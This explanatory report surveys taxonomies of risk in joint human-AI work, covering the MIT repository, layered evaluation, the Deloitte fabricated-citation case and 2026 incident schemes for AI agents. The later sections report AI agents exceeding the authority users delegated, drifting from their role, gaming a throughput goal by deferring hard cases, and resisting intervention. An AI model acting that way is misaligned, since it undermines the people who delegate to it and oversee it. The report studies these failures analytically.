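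A real entry has the same problem. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes the database, has a page titled *Over- or under-reliance* that reproduces a risk from IBM's AI Risk Atlas. According to the entry, over-reliance occurs when a person accepts a model's output that is likely to be incorrect. This requires both a poor output and a person who accepts it, but the entity is listed as "human". The entry also covers under-reliance, which is under "Overreliance and unsafe use" because the repository has no subdomain named for it.

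A source's wording can determine how a cause is coded. Coders followed each author's phrasing rather than inferring what the author meant, which kept their own opinions out of the data. But "the system issues wrong recommendations that staff follow" points to the AI as the cause, while "staff follow wrong recommendations" points to the humans, even though both describe the same event. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this problem for bias, where authors may hold developers responsible but write that "the model generates" something.

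The remaining option, "other", accounts for 21 per cent of coded risks, or about 310 entries. In the 2025 version, it covered risks with some other cause or an ambiguous one. The 2026 version widened the definition to include risks that arise from human-AI interaction "rather than either agent alone". This is an improvement in principle, but "other" still includes risks whose authors didn't specify a cause, and the code doesn't distinguish them from the rest. The category's share was 20 per cent under the old definition, so the new wording seems to have had little effect on the coding.

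An early draft had separate options for risks with both internal and external causes and for risks with no clear cause. Under the final rules, risks that fit several options go into "other", along with those with no clear cause.

The entity field works well in parts of the database. In the 2025 version, 90 per cent of risks about false or misleading information had AI as the entity, which few people would dispute. The code "other" was most common in the two subdomains closest to joint work between people and AI, at 45 per cent for loss of agency and autonomy and 33 per cent for over-reliance. Slattery and colleagues think that researchers may disagree about the origins of such risks, or that the risks may be more complex than others. Part of the reason is probably that the field records only one origin when there are often two.

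### Accountability under two headings

The repository has no subdomain for accountability. The 2025 version covers it under governance failure (6.5), where it is hard to determine who is liable when a system causes harm, and under lack of transparency (7.4), where opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible. A researcher has to search both headings and discard much unrelated material, because 6.5 also includes slow regulation and 7.4 includes users who distrust what they can't understand.

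The benefits claimant doesn't fit well under either heading. Even if the model were fully transparent, the office and the vendor would still send her to each other. "Governance failure" (6.5) is closer, but its short definition concerns regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, whereas the missing appeal desk is one office's failure. The choice of heading also affects the repair, because explaining the model's calculation would help with 7.4, while 6.5 requires a rule about who must answer.

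### The language-model taxonomy of 2022

Domain 5 came from an earlier scheme, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published it in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It also separates risks that people had already observed from those they only anticipated.

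Slattery and colleagues started from this list because it was widely cited and unusually broad. The risks that most often did not fit concerned system safety, security, and competition or weak governance among developers. The team added a seventh domain for safety failures and new subdomains for the others, but kept the human-computer interaction area and its name.

That area covered harms that arise when people converse with an AI system. Weidinger and colleagues worried that people would take a fluent system for something like a person, overestimate its abilities and rely on it when doing so was unsafe. Users might also confide private information, which would give others a way to exploit their trust. An assistant with a female name and a submissive manner could reinforce a stereotype of women.

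The emphasis on conversation has lasted. PromptRiskDB has 53 entries under 5.1, about 3.5 per cent of the risks coded by domain in 2026, and anthropomorphism is the most common category among them. At least 22 of the 53 come from four publications led by researchers at DeepMind or its successor, Google DeepMind. Three of these publications are by Weidinger's group, and the fourth is a long report on AI assistants. The subdomain therefore largely reflects one research programme, and its size depends partly on how finely that programme divided its categories.

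### Three layers of evidence

In 2023, Weidinger and a partly different group of coauthors proposed another way to organise the subject in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They kept a list of risk areas but added three layers at which to evaluate any of them, each taking in more of the setting than the last. The table illustrates the layers with examples from the benefits office.

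| Layer | What an evaluator examines | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system's outputs and technical parts, in isolation | Run old claims with back pay through the system and count the misreadings |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use the system | Give officers claims with known errors and count how many they catch |
| Systemic impact | Effects on the institutions, society, economy and environment around the system | Follow claimants who lost support and record arrears, evictions and appeals |

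A single risk can produce evidence at all three layers. For misinformation, an evaluator can measure how often a model makes false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether public knowledge suffers. The main change from 2022 is that human interaction, which had been one of six subjects, is now a layer that also applies to subjects such as discrimination and misinformation. Evaluators working on those subjects could previously leave it to somebody else.

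The argument for the outer layers comes from system safety. Testing the model alone leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose and under what conditions, so a model can test well and still cause harm when deployed. In the benefits office, the model's score on a capability test would be the same whether officers catch one error in five or four in five. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that capability tests are necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. They surveyed existing safety evaluations and found that most covered only the capability layer.

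Even a very good model would not make the officers irrelevant. A system that never misread back pay would give them no such error to miss, which is why capability tests remain worth running. But officers could still overrule correct recommendations, and claimants would still have nobody to appeal to. Also, no finite test can show that a model never errs.

The outer layers, human interaction and systemic effects, are also hard to study in practice. An interaction study is informative only if it reproduces the conditions of the job, because volunteers with an hour to spare will probably catch more errors than officers with sixty claims to close. Evidence of systemic effects becomes available late and is hard to attribute to the AI system, since rent arrears, for example, also rise when rents do. Both kinds of study can become outdated when the vendor updates the model.

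### Origin and evidence

A cause code records where a harm originated, and a layer indicates where to look for evidence of it. They are easy to confuse because the cause "AI" resembles the layer "capability", and the cause "human" resembles the layer "human interaction". Suppose the vendor's engineers trained the system on too few claims with back pay. The origin is a human decision made before deployment, but an evaluator would find the fault by testing the model. A confusing screen may also originate with the vendor, but the evidence appears only when officers use it.

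For joint work, the one advantage of sorting by cause is that it produces totals. The repository can show that authors attribute slightly more risks to AI than to humans, and MIT's incident tracker uses the same fields for recorded events. But the totals count human and AI causes separately, so an analyst can't tell from them how often a model's error and a person's failure to check occurred together, which is what the benefits office would most need to know.

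Sorting by layer handles the combination better. At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people and the system working together, so they can count both the errors officers accept and the correct recommendations they reject. Later researchers have extended the scheme to AI agents in workplaces, where this matters even more. Losses can't be added up across layers, though, because the same loss can appear at every layer. The scheme also has no clear place for the organisation. The quota of sixty affects how officers use the system, but it is a management policy, and an evaluator could reasonably study it at either of the outer layers or overlook it at both.

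Sorting a harm by layer also doesn't establish who is responsible for it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest who should run the tests, with model developers mainly covering capability, firms that build products covering interaction, and public bodies taking a large part in studying systemic effects. But running a test is a different duty from fixing the problems it finds. If a study shows that officers miss four out of five errors, the office can blame the vendor's screen and the vendor can blame the office's quota, and the result would be consistent with both explanations.

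## Telling model error from a breakdown in the workflow

When the office and the vendor blame each other, an investigator has good reason to start with the model. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make the case for doing so in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. Much of the debate about AI ethics concerns whether a system is fair or fits people's values. Raji and colleagues think people in this debate often skip the earlier question of whether the system does its job or brings any benefit at all.

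### The case for starting with the model

Raji and colleagues used case studies to sort failures of function into four groups. The examples in the table apply their groups to the benefits office.

| Group | Failures in the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | A vendor sells a tool that is supposed to detect dishonest claimants from their faces |
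| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | The system treats every deposit as wages and gives no warning about unusual sums |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness; failure under attack; unanticipated interactions | Employers change the layout of their payslips, and the system misreads the new ones |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | The vendor advertises an accuracy that it never measured |

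Suppose the office spends a year training officers to question recommendations from a system that can't distinguish wages from back pay. The officers will catch more errors, but the office will be paying for both the system and the people who correct its mistakes. The office might do better without the system, but studying the officers won't show whether it would.

Focusing on whether a system works also points to remedies that policymakers tend to overlook. Consumer protection and product liability laws already cover goods that don't do what the seller promised, whereas a regulator acting against an unfair system first has to settle what fairness means. Starting with the workflow can understate a vendor's responsibility, because almost any bad output can be described as one the operator should have caught.

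The argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints the four groups, notes that representative tests of such models are difficult to design, so it is hard to say definitively whether they work. A chatbot has no single job, so testers can't check it the way they would check a system that only assesses housing claims.

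*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents at work, places Raji and colleagues among the researchers who explain risk mainly at the level of the model. That is only partly fair, since their four groups also cover salespeople's exaggerations and uses that the designers failed to anticipate, which are not in the model. But all four groups concern a product that fails in some way, so an officer who overrules a correct recommendation doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

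### Drawing the boundary around more than the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) looks at what researchers miss when they study the model alone. It describes the boundaries they can draw around what they study. The narrowest contains only the model, and comparing its outputs with its inputs is enough to measure accuracy. A wider boundary includes the data and labels, so researchers can look for bias between groups. A "sociotechnical frame" adds the decisions of the people and institutions that use the output.

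Their example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The tool produces a score, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and that decision is what matters to the defendant. Judges may defer to the score, ignore it, or depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others. A vendor's guarantee that treatment will differ between racial groups by no more than a certain percentage can therefore be true of the tool's scores but not of the court's decisions.

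Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 Black defendants and 80 of 100 white defendants. A judge follows every recommendation for the white defendants but detains 10 of the Black defendants the tool recommended releasing. The court's release rates then differ by ten percentage points, which no test of the tool would detect because the disparity comes from the judge's decisions.

Selbst and colleagues go further and call it a category error to treat fairness as a property of a technical tool, because they see it as a property of social and legal systems such as courts. One can accept the point about boundaries without accepting this claim. If a judge follows biased scores, the detentions will be biased too, so testing the tool still gives the court information it needs.

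Wider boundaries also have a drawback. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a boundary around every person and institution connected with a tool would remove the benefit of simplifying. They recommend including at least one technical element and one social element. For the benefits office, that boundary might include the model and the officers but leave out the appeal desk.

De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the social side has its own levels at which people can leave out something important. They distinguish algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional frames and trace how an omission in one can cause problems in the others. A breakdown in "the workflow" could therefore mean an officer's habit, a manager's quota or a gap in the law, and different people would have to fix each one.

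### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an AI system answers 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The people using it accept 70 of the wrong answers and override 90 of the right ones.

| | People accept the answer | People override the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900) | 810 right outcomes | 90 wrong outcomes |
| AI wrong (100) | 70 wrong outcomes | 30 right outcomes |

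The AI alone would have produced 100 wrong outcomes. People corrected 30 of its mistakes but added 90 of their own, bringing the total to 160. An investigator who looked only for model errors would find the remaining 70 and miss the 90 that people added, which are more than half the total.

To compare repairs, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of its wrong answers that people accept, and *q* the share of its right answers that they override. The number of wrong outcomes in *N* cases is then *N* × [(1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*]. In the example, this is 1,000 × (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 160. Each repair in the next table halves one of the three error rates.

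| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Raise accuracy from 90% to 95% | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Halve the acceptance of wrong answers | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Halve the overriding of right answers | 70 | 45 | 115 |

If people override one in ten of a model's right answers, improving the model from 900 right answers in 1,000 cases to 950 increases the number of right answers they override from 90 to 95. Even a perfect model would leave 100 wrong outcomes.

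The ranking of the repairs depends on an office's own error and override rates, so the office has to know them before it can choose. If people had overridden only 2 per cent of right answers, there would have been 88 wrong outcomes before any repair. Raising accuracy to 95 per cent would have cut them to 54, while halving those overrides would have cut them only to 79.

The office could also remove the people, which would leave 100 wrong outcomes, fewer than with any repair in the table. But this comparison counts all wrong outcomes as equally bad. People prevent 30 AI mistakes and cause 90 wrongful overrides, so they are worth keeping if an AI mistake does more than three times as much damage as a wrongful override. That could well be true if the AI's mistakes make tenants lose their homes and the overrides only delay a payment. The arithmetic also leaves out anything else the people do,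 such as explaining a decision to the person it affects.

All these comparisons assume that people keep accepting and overriding at the same rates after the change. Selbst and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in their account of the "Ripple Effect Trap", the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people already there. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. They may also use scores differently once they see them every day.

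Either repair could lose much of its benefit in this way. Officers who seldom meet an error may stop looking for errors, and if they accept all 50 mistakes of the 95 per cent model, the total is 145 instead of 130. Officers who learned where the old version went wrong may also distrust its replacement. If they override 14 per cent of the new model's right answers, the total rises to 168, which is worse than before the improvement. Halving the overrides has a similar problem, because a manager who tells officers to trust the system will probably get them to accept more of its mistakes too. If they accept 90 of the 100 mistakes, the total is 135 rather than 115, and the more accurate model becomes the better choice. The formula cannot predict how both rates will change, but experiments on reliance can measure it.

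### Two counterfactual questions

An investigator usually has one harm to explain, not a thousand cases. Two questions help to locate it:

- **The output question:** would the harm have happened if the AI's output had been correct?
- **The workflow question:** would the harm have happened if the workflow had been sound?

The output question resembles Hoffmann and Frase's test for whether an event counts as an AI harm, and the workflow question covers what their test omits.

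| With a correct output | With a sound workflow | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | Model error | The system makes a mistake so subtle that a competent officer with the file open would accept it |
| Harm | No harm | Workflow breakdown | An officer overrules a correct recommendation to pay |
| No harm | No harm | Both, and either repair would have been enough | The cleaner loses her support because the system misreads her back pay and the officer doesn't check |
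| Harm | Harm | A cause outside both | The law sets the benefit below the rent, and the office applies it correctly |

In the cleaner's case, the answer to both questions is "no". The office can truthfully say that she would have been fine if the model had worked, and the vendor can truthfully say the same about somebody checking, so neither statement settles who is to blame. The choice of repair has to depend on other things, such as what each repair costs, who can make it and which other harms it would prevent.

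The thousand cases show how common this could be. Suppose that a sound workflow would catch 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes and override none of its right answers, and that the 20 mistakes it would miss are among the 70 that people accept now. Then 90 of the 160 wrong outcomes are workflow breakdowns alone, 20 are model errors alone, and 50 are both. A perfect model would have prevented 70 of them and a sound workflow 140. Those figures add up to 210 because both include the same 50 outcomes. Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 would require a rule for allocating those 50, which can't be derived from the facts of the cases.

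The workflow question is useful only if there is a standard for a "sound" workflow. What a competent person would do with adequate time and access to the records is a more reasonable standard than catching every mistake. If a sound workflow had to catch every mistake, every model error would also be a workflow breakdown, and the vendor would never be solely at fault. People will still disagree about how much time is adequate, and a quota of sixty claims may be normal in the trade.

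Deciding whether an output is correct can be just as difficult. The output question has no answer for Raji and colleagues' impossible tasks, such as reading honesty from a face, because no output would be correct. La Malfa and colleagues point out that risks can also arise when every component seems to work. In one of their examples, a diagnostic agent puts off difficult cases because its owners optimise it for the number of cases it handles. The agent has made no error by the standard of the goal it was given. An investigator who asks the workflow question will find the problem only if they count the choice of goal as part of the workflow.

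### One report under several schemes

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. The review cost about A$440,000. In August 2025 a journalist asked the department about references in the final report. The department later released correspondence that includes the enquiry and letters from its deputy secretary (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The report cited two books by the academic Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. An article it attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

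On 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based set of tools for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used generative AI for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations from a list of sources. Deloitte wrote that its staff had received training and had reviewed the output but had not caught every error.

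Six days later Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department that AI had caused the errors. She added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked the firm to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the price.

For the false references, the answer to both counterfactual questions is "no". Correct output from the citation tools would have prevented them, and so would looking up each book before publication. The failure to tell the client department about the AI use was a workflow breakdown alone, because the department would have been just as uninformed if every citation had been correct. Investigators should therefore ask the two questions about each harm separately.

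Even the answer about the references is somewhat uncertain. Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who first noticed the errors, told the *Guardian*, in an article indexed by the AI Incident Database, that the corrected version replaced single fake references with several new ones. If Deloitte could replace a claim's source so easily, the claim may never have been based on that source, and better formatting would only have hidden that. Deloitte maintains that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations.

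The event has been labelled under three schemes. Raji and colleagues published theirs three years before the event, so the label in their row of the table comes from applying their scheme to it afterward.

| Scheme | Label | Repair that follows from the label |
|---|---|---|
| MIT taxonomy, in the AI Incident Database | False or misleading information; caused by AI; unintentional; after deployment | Use a model that invents fewer references |
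| OECD | Economic or property harm; reputational harm | Refund the client and correct the record |
| Wang and colleagues | "Failure goes undetected" | Have a person look up every source before publication |
| Raji and colleagues | Engineering failure: missing safety features | Build a tool that checks citations against a library catalogue |

A program assigned the MIT label in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1193* and named AI as the cause. Deloitte's staff seem at first to have reached a different view. An unnamed source told the *Australian Financial Review*, in a report that the database reproduces, that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and had drawn no conclusion about AI tools. A coder working from that account would have entered "human", and the obvious fix would have been more staff training, although Deloitte said the staff had already been trained.

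The OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) also classifies the harm inconsistently. It lists economic and reputational harm, but its AI-written explanation justifies the classification by a breach of legal rights and obligations. It lists government and business as the affected parties, while the AI Incident Database also counts Crawford, Adams and other scholars among those harmed, along with Deloitte itself. Who counts as harmed affects what repair is needed, because a refund to the government does not help an academic credited with books she never wrote.

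Wang and colleagues classify the event by the missed check, which is probably the most useful label for a firm that wants to avoid a repeat. However, they attribute the false references to a GPT-4o tool chain, while Deloitte distinguishes the approved tool chain from the tools its staff used on the citations. If the approved tools had invented the references, the department would have reason to re-examine how it approved those tools. On Deloitte's account, the department had no chance to assess the use of the other tools.

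It isn't clear how the review failed. In September Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and missed some errors. In October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm needs a better procedure if staff followed the existing one and still missed the errors, or a way to enforce that procedure if they skipped it.

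The responses so far mostly concern money, contracts and the published record. Deloitte gave a partial refund and issued a corrected report in September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes government plans to require consultancies on its supplier panels to declare any intended use of AI when they quote for work. The government also plans to add contract terms that keep the consultancies fully responsible for the result.

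A duty to declare AI use would address the department's complaint that nobody told it, but it wouldn't catch a false reference unless the declaration prompted somebody to look the reference up. In October 2026 Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on a different AI-aided report, about universities. That report contained both fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc (2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). A reviewer who checked only the references would have missed the wrong sums.

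## Taxonomies built for people working with AI

Of the four schemes applied to the Deloitte report, only the one by Wang and colleagues has a label for the missed check. It is one of three taxonomies from 2026 that deal only with joint work between people and AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) gathers risks from research on several professions. La Malfa and colleagues used a language model to generate examples of what could go wrong in about two thousand job tasks. All three have a category for an officer who stops checking, but their evidence is so different that their numbers can't be compared directly.

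### Four stages and six clusters

Ahmed and colleagues classify risks to collaboration, meaning anything that stops a person and an AI system from achieving together what neither could alone. They draw on published studies of journalism and creative work, management, education and science, healthcare, and defence. They don't explain how they searched for studies or which ones they left out, so a risk may be missing from their list because they didn't come across it.

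The four stages follow a collaboration over time. In task allocation, people decide which work to give the AI system, often badly because they misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Interaction is the daily work of reading and using the output. During feedback, people should learn where the system is reliable, which is difficult if it doesn't show how uncertain it is. Adoption is the long period in which the system becomes routine, skills decline, and nobody is sure who is responsible for mistakes.

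Ahmed and colleagues also sort the risks into six clusters. The last column of the table applies them to the benefits office.

| Cluster | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust miscalibration | Reliance that doesn't match what the system can do | An officer accepts everything unread, or sees one bad mistake and then rejects sound recommendations |
| Cognitive burden | The mental work of following, interpreting and checking AI output | An officer has to read a page of explanation for each of sixty claims |
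| Accountability gap | Uncertainty about who is responsible for a decision | The office and the vendor each send the claimant to the other |
| Capability erosion | Loss of skill and judgement through long reliance | After two years an officer can no longer assess a claim from payslips |
| Goal misalignment | The system optimises something other than what people value | The vendor tunes the system to close claims quickly |
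| AI anxiety and technostress | Strain from fear of replacement and from constantly adapting to new tools | Officers expect to lose their jobs and dread each software update |

Ahmed and colleagues chart the clusters against the professions but not against the stages, so readers have to work out when each cluster tends to appear. The clusters also overlap. "Epistemic drift" falls under goal misalignment, where it means people gradually adopt the machine's criteria. Elsewhere in the paper it means workers lose confidence in their own expertise, which sounds more like capability erosion.

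### Cognitive burden and technostress

The category of cognitive burden covers people the outcome schemes leave out, such as the nurses who each spend an hour a day correcting AI-drafted notes. Shelby and colleagues' "increased labor" category does not include them.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) divides the burden of working with AI in software engineering into oversight burden and cognitive overload. Oversight burden is the work of assuring the quality of the AI system's output. Cognitive overload is the mental strain of processing that output, for example when an engineer has to rewrite a prompt several times and loses concentration each time. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A second reviewer would share the oversight work but wouldn't do much for an engineer who keeps losing concentration.

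The burden grows with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking accuracy and anticipating consequences. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Users who face repeated approval requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

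Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent reported mental fatigue from it. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. One of the researchers said that many of them were seen as high performers, so they may already have had heavier workloads.

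The idea of technostress predates generative AI. In *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 young professionals and found that its familiar forms persist, while generative AI adds others, such as worries about rules and compliance. Fifteen interviews can show what the strain is like, but they are too few to show how widespread it is. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* likewise treats such studies as explanations of how AI affects workers, not as measures of how much burnout it causes. One study in the review found that the same technology could cause technostress and also help people cope.

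Cognitive burden is an awkward category because it can be both a harm and a hazard. Exhaustion harms an officer and also makes a claimant more likely to lose money. If the officer copes by no longer reading the payslips, the strain eases, but the harm shifts to the claimant. A manager whose survey finds the staff relaxed therefore can't conclude that they are checking claims.

### A cascade from burden to dependence

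Ahmed and colleagues think that risks in one cluster set off risks in others. Applied to the benefits office, one chain of the links they propose would run as follows:

1. The office wants officers to check the system, so it adds a detailed explanation to every recommendation.
2. Officers now have sixty explanations a day to read as well as sixty claims, which increases their cognitive burden.
3. They save effort by accepting recommendations that look well argued. This is trust miscalibration.
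4. After months of accepting, they are out of practice at assessing claims. This is capability erosion.
5. They begin to doubt their own judgement and worry about their jobs, which adds AI anxiety.
6. Tired and anxious officers leave still more decisions to the system, which returns them to step 3.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the strength and direction of these links as "largely untested". Some evidence fits step 3. The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But interviews can't establish that the difficulty of review caused them to rely on tests, since people also take shortcuts when they are bored or in a hurry.

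A further problem with step 3 is that burden could push officers the other way. Ahmed and colleagues themselves say that people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. An overloaded officer might likewise ignore the system and decide from habit, and so could overrule correct recommendations. As long as the model allows either result, evidence of either will seem to confirm it. A proper test would require predicting which officers will defer to the system and which will ignore it.

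If the cascade is real, repairing one part can damage another, as the well-meant explanations do in step 1. In a second example from Ahmed and colleagues, designs that force people to think before accepting a recommendation can reduce over-reliance but also add work and frustration. The paper lists 22 specific problems with proposed frameworks, and the proposals for each problem fall under only one cluster, partly because each row in the list is already a single narrow problem.

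### Scenarios for 2,078 job tasks

La Malfa and colleagues classify risk scenarios, which are short descriptions of how an AI agent could cause trouble in a particular job task. They wanted to cover slow or unnoticed problems that never reach an incident database. The tasks come from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and cover 209 roles in 20 industries. For example, one task for an acute care nurse is to diagnose conditions that could make a patient deteriorate rapidly.

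The team extended the three layers from Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper. At the capability layer, they separated the agents, their goals and their environment. At the human interaction layer, they listed five kinds of relationship, including those between colleagues, which can change when a manager uses AI-generated targets to judge staff. They put this framework into a prompt and asked gpt-4o-mini for up to five risks per task. It produced 8,356 risks, about four per task, and labelled each one for severity and whether the agent supported or replaced the worker.

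The same model then matched the scenarios to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. The researchers reviewed the themes that didn't fit and added categories for them. They also incorporated 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a test of live agents. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories.

| Group | Categories, with share of the generated scenarios |
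|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions 30.6%; defective outputs 8.0%; discriminatory outcomes 4.2%; manipulative behaviour 0.1% |
| Human | Capability erosion 21.3%; physical risks 5.6%; psychological and social risks 4.1%; employment displacement 1.0% |
| Organisational | Operational failures 8.9%; reputational risks 6.2%; financial losses 5.8%; strategic failures 3.5% |
| Societal | Societal functioning 0.4%; environment and ecosystems 0.4%; geopolitical and security risks, which come only from recorded incidents |

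Erroneous actions are cases in which an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. The model rated 88 per cent of them high or critical in severity. Fabrication, the fault in the Deloitte report, accounts for only 57 scenarios in the whole collection.

The capability erosion category combines over-reliance with loss of skill, so its 21.3 per cent figure does not measure lost skill, even within the collection. Of its 1,782 scenarios, 1,420 are about workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Someone can stop checking and still know how to do it, in which case the problem is over-reliance, and a lower quota might solve it within a week. A worker who has forgotten how to check needs retraining.

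These shares don't measure how often the risks occur, because a language model wrote the scenarios. The model received the same request for every task, regardless of how many people perform it. The prompt also included an instruction to consider human interaction, so the model would have produced many such risks however often they occur at work. Forty-five workers rated a sample of the scenarios as plausible, with an average of 4.03 out of 5, but plausible events can be rare. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares describe only their collection and may depend on the tasks, the prompt and the model.

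### Augmentation and automation

The scenarios differ between augmentation, where the agent supports a worker, and automation, where it does the task alone. Augmentation accounts for 97.0 per cent of the scenarios involving capability erosion and 69.5 per cent of those involving erroneous actions. Automation accounts for 98.8 per cent of the scenarios involving employment displacement, 90.9 per cent of those involving financial losses and 83.5 per cent of those involving operational failures. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that augmentation concentrates risk in the worker and automation in the organisation. They recommend skill assessments and a protected right to override for augmentation, and fail-safes and audit trails for automation.

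Much of the contrast follows from the definitions. An agent can't make a worker careless about checking if no worker is involved, and it can hardly displace someone whom it only assists. The result for erroneous actions is more informative, but 69.5 per cent is only moderately above the average, since the published percentages imply that about 57 per cent of all scenarios involve augmentation.

La Malfa and colleagues also infer that better model accuracy alone won't prevent erroneous actions, because a person is usually present and acts on the flawed output. But most of these scenarios begin with an agent that misreads something or recommends the wrong thing, so many resemble the cleaner's case, where either repair would have been enough.

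Because the scheme starts from jobs, it has good categories for workers and employers but poorer ones for the people they serve. The benefits claimant doesn't work in the office, and the scheme puts "financial losses" in its organisational group. A coder could record the system's mistake as an erroneous recommendation, but would have no obvious place to record the claimant's rent arrears.

### Twelve failure modes

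Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into three stages, adapted from design guidelines by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, and developed the failure modes within each stage. They also divided the incidents by the agent's autonomy. It was low in 453 incidents, where a person directed the work or took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high in the other 242, where the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

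| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low / high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 / 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 / 40 |
| | Limited visibility | People can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 / 19 |
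| | Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 / 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 / 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 / 38 |
| | No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 / 54 |
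| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent, or hand over to a person, doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 / 17 |
| | No effective repair | People can't undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a remedy | 42 | 22 / 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 56 | 43 / 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 / 28 |
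| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | People come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 54 | 49 / 5 |

Coders could give an incident several modes, and the 695 incidents received 1,142 labels in total. The benefits claimant's case would probably get two, "failure goes undetected" and "no effective repair". A case in which an officer overruled a correct recommendation would not appear in the collection, because the agent did nothing wrong.

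### Longer gaps between points of human involvement

All twelve failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. According to Wang and colleagues, the failures take different forms because a more autonomous agent does more before a human is next involved. How long it works alone depends on how someone has set it up, so the same model can fail differently in two offices.

"Failure goes undetected" illustrates the difference between low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues code Deloitte's false references as low autonomy. The references were in a finished document that any reader could check, and an academic did. The high-autonomy example is an agent from Lovable, whose product builds web applications. The agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nobody noticed, and the flaw went out in more than 170 applications, one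 of which exposed 18,697 user records. A false reference misleads people only if they rely on it, but the faulty access check was letting unauthorized users in before anyone had looked at it.

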